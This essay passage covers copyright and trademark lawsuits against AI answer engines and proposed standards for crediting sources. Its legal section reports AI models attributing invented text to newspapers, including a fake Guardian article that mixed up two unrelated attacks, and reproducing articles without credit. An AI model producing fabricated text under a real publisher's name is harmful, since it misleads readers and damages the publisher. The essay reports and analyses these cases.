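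The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in October 2024. They allege that it copied their articles into its search index, reproduced parts of them in answers, and encouraged users to "skip the links". They also accuse it of attributing invented text to their newspapers. An August 2025 ruling decided only where the case would be heard. *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued Perplexity separately in December 2025.

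The Cohere case has produced the most informative ruling. Advance and 13 other publishers alleged that Cohere's models gave users copies and close summaries of their articles. Cohere argued that its summaries took only facts, which copyright doesn't protect. In November 2025 the judge let the claim about summaries continue, because some might be close enough to the originals in wording and structure to infringe. She did not decide whether they infringe, or whether fair use, the American exception for certain kinds of copying, would excuse them.

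The judge also let the claim about false credit proceed. In one of the publishers' examples, a user asked for a *Guardian* article about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel. Cohere's model produced a fake article under the newspaper's name that mixed in details of a shooting in Nova Scotia. Trademark law can apply because readers may believe the text came from *The Guardian*.

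Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued over a chatbot's summary of its article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such an answer makes the publisher's work available to the public, whether training a model counts as copying, and whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's request prompts the answer. The Court of Justice's answers bind national courts throughout the EU, so they could affect many larger cases.

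None of these cases would establish a general right to credit. American trademark law can help a newspaper that is named as the source of something it didn't write, but offers little help when its reporting appears without its name. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that this law doesn't require a seller to credit whoever created the ideas or expression in a product. Many European countries give authors a right to be named, but that right protects their works, not the facts in them. A short answer listing the tomatoes that survived the gardener's trial would probably break none of these rules, even without a citation.

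### Proposed standards for citations

Since the law leaves most uncredited use alone, researchers and publishers have proposed standards of their own.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Who has a reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every page retrieved | What the engine read, including pages it didn't cite | AI companies that want to keep their search methods secret |
| Wikimedia's requests | When an answer relies on Wikipedia | AI companies that want to keep readers on their own sites |
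| News publishers' principles | The original news source behind an answer | AI companies, and publishers that mostly repeat others' reporting |
| Machine-readable preferences | What a site permits, but not what an engine did | AI companies that depend on free access |

Strauss and colleagues proposed logs in which each entry would give a page's stable identifier and a score for its relevance to the question. The identifier needs to be stable because one article can have several web addresses, and addresses change. With a common format, auditors could compare engines without working out what each company means by a "source".

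The relevance score would improve on the raw attribution gap. If four of the seven uncited pages in the tomato example scored close to zero, the auditor could focus on the other three. But a high score would show only that a page matched the question, so the magazine's page could score as high as the gardener's even if the model used nothing from the magazine's page.

A company could also leave entries out of its log. Publishers could catch some omissions by comparing the log with their server records, which show when a crawler fetched a page. This wouldn't work if the engine used a stored copy or bought the text from a data broker, so a reliable system would need an auditor with access to the company's own records.

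Companies have some legitimate reasons to resist publishing their logs in full. The logs could help rivals copy a search system and help marketers manipulate it, and detailed entries might reveal what individual users asked. These risks justify limiting who sees the logs, but they don't justify failing to keep them. The CMA already limits access to Google's compliance reports in this way. It receives the confidential version and expects Google to publish a summary or an edited version.

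The Wikimedia Foundation has asked AI companies to credit Wikipedia's contributors, give readers a way to visit and take part, and support the site financially through its paid service. A link to the article usually satisfies Wikipedia's licence when someone reuses its text. An engine that takes only facts from an article doesn't have to link to it, so for many answers Wikimedia is asking for more than the licence requires. A visible invitation to edit could help Wikipedia more than a small numbered link.

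News organisations made wider demands in 2025, when the EBU and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA launched the principles *News Integrity in the Age of AI*. Under these principles, AI companies should get permission before using news, recognise its value fairly, and make the original source visible and accessible. Crediting the original source would require much more than linking to a page that supports the sentence. An engine would have to identify who published a fact first, which proved difficult even for the news index. If engines could do this well, outlets that mostly rewrite agency reports and rivals' stories would lose credit.

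Machine-readable preferences would let a site tell crawlers how its content may be used. Cloudflare's version, introduced in September 2025, adds separate signals to robots.txt for search, for use as input to AI answers, and for training. A site could allow search and refuse the other two uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has a group working on a common vocabulary for these preferences.

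Such signals would save publishers from learning a different setting for every AI company, but a crawler can ignore them. They also usually let a site refuse to supply AI answers but not require credit in them. Cloudflare's three signals, for example, can't express "use this page only if you link to it". Google warned the CMA that building one page-level control would be damaging if the industry then settled on another. The CMA has agreed to consider changing its order if a common standard emerges.

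### Is credit owed?

These proposals assume that an engine owes something to the pages behind its answers. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone did the work that made the page valuable.
2. The engine used that work in its answer.
3. Anyone who uses another person's work should acknowledge it when this is easy to do.
4. The engine can easily identify and name the pages it used.

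If all four are true, the engine should credit the page. The first is true of the gardener, but only partly true of a magazine that copied the results. Tian and colleagues found that the second is false for many uncited pages.

The third premise comes from scholarship and journalism, where common knowledge, such as the capital of Germany, needs no citation. The case for credit is strongest when a page supplied something specific that few others could, such as the results of a six-year trial. The fourth premise is only partly true today, because an engine can easily list the pages it fetched but cannot easily identify the ones that shaped the answer.

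The best objection to citation standards for AI answers is that people also read many pages and cite few, and software shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. If a gardener reads ten websites about blight and then recommends a tomato variety to a neighbour, nobody would accuse the gardener of wrongdoing for not naming the websites.

This objection succeeds for pages the engine read but didn't use. It is much weaker for pages that supplied the substance of an answer. An engine that gives the same advice to hundreds of strangers is more like a magazine columnist than a neighbour, and readers would rightly criticise a columnist who published the gardener's results without naming the gardener. The neighbour may also have forgotten where the advice came from, whereas the engine fetched the page seconds earlier and can keep a record. This second reply doesn't work for facts a model learned in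 training, because the engine has no record of their source.

The neighbour also visited the ten websites, whereas an engine's crawler brings them none of the benefits of a reader. This is a good reply to the argument that engines merely do what readers have always done. However, it supports a claim to visits or money more than a claim to credit, because naming a source doesn't replace the reader it lost.

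Even if an engine's operator accepted the whole argument, the engine might credit the magazine for the gardener's work. But the magazine's editors knew whose trial they were reprinting, so they have the first duty to name the gardener. If they include a name and a link, the engine can credit the gardener.
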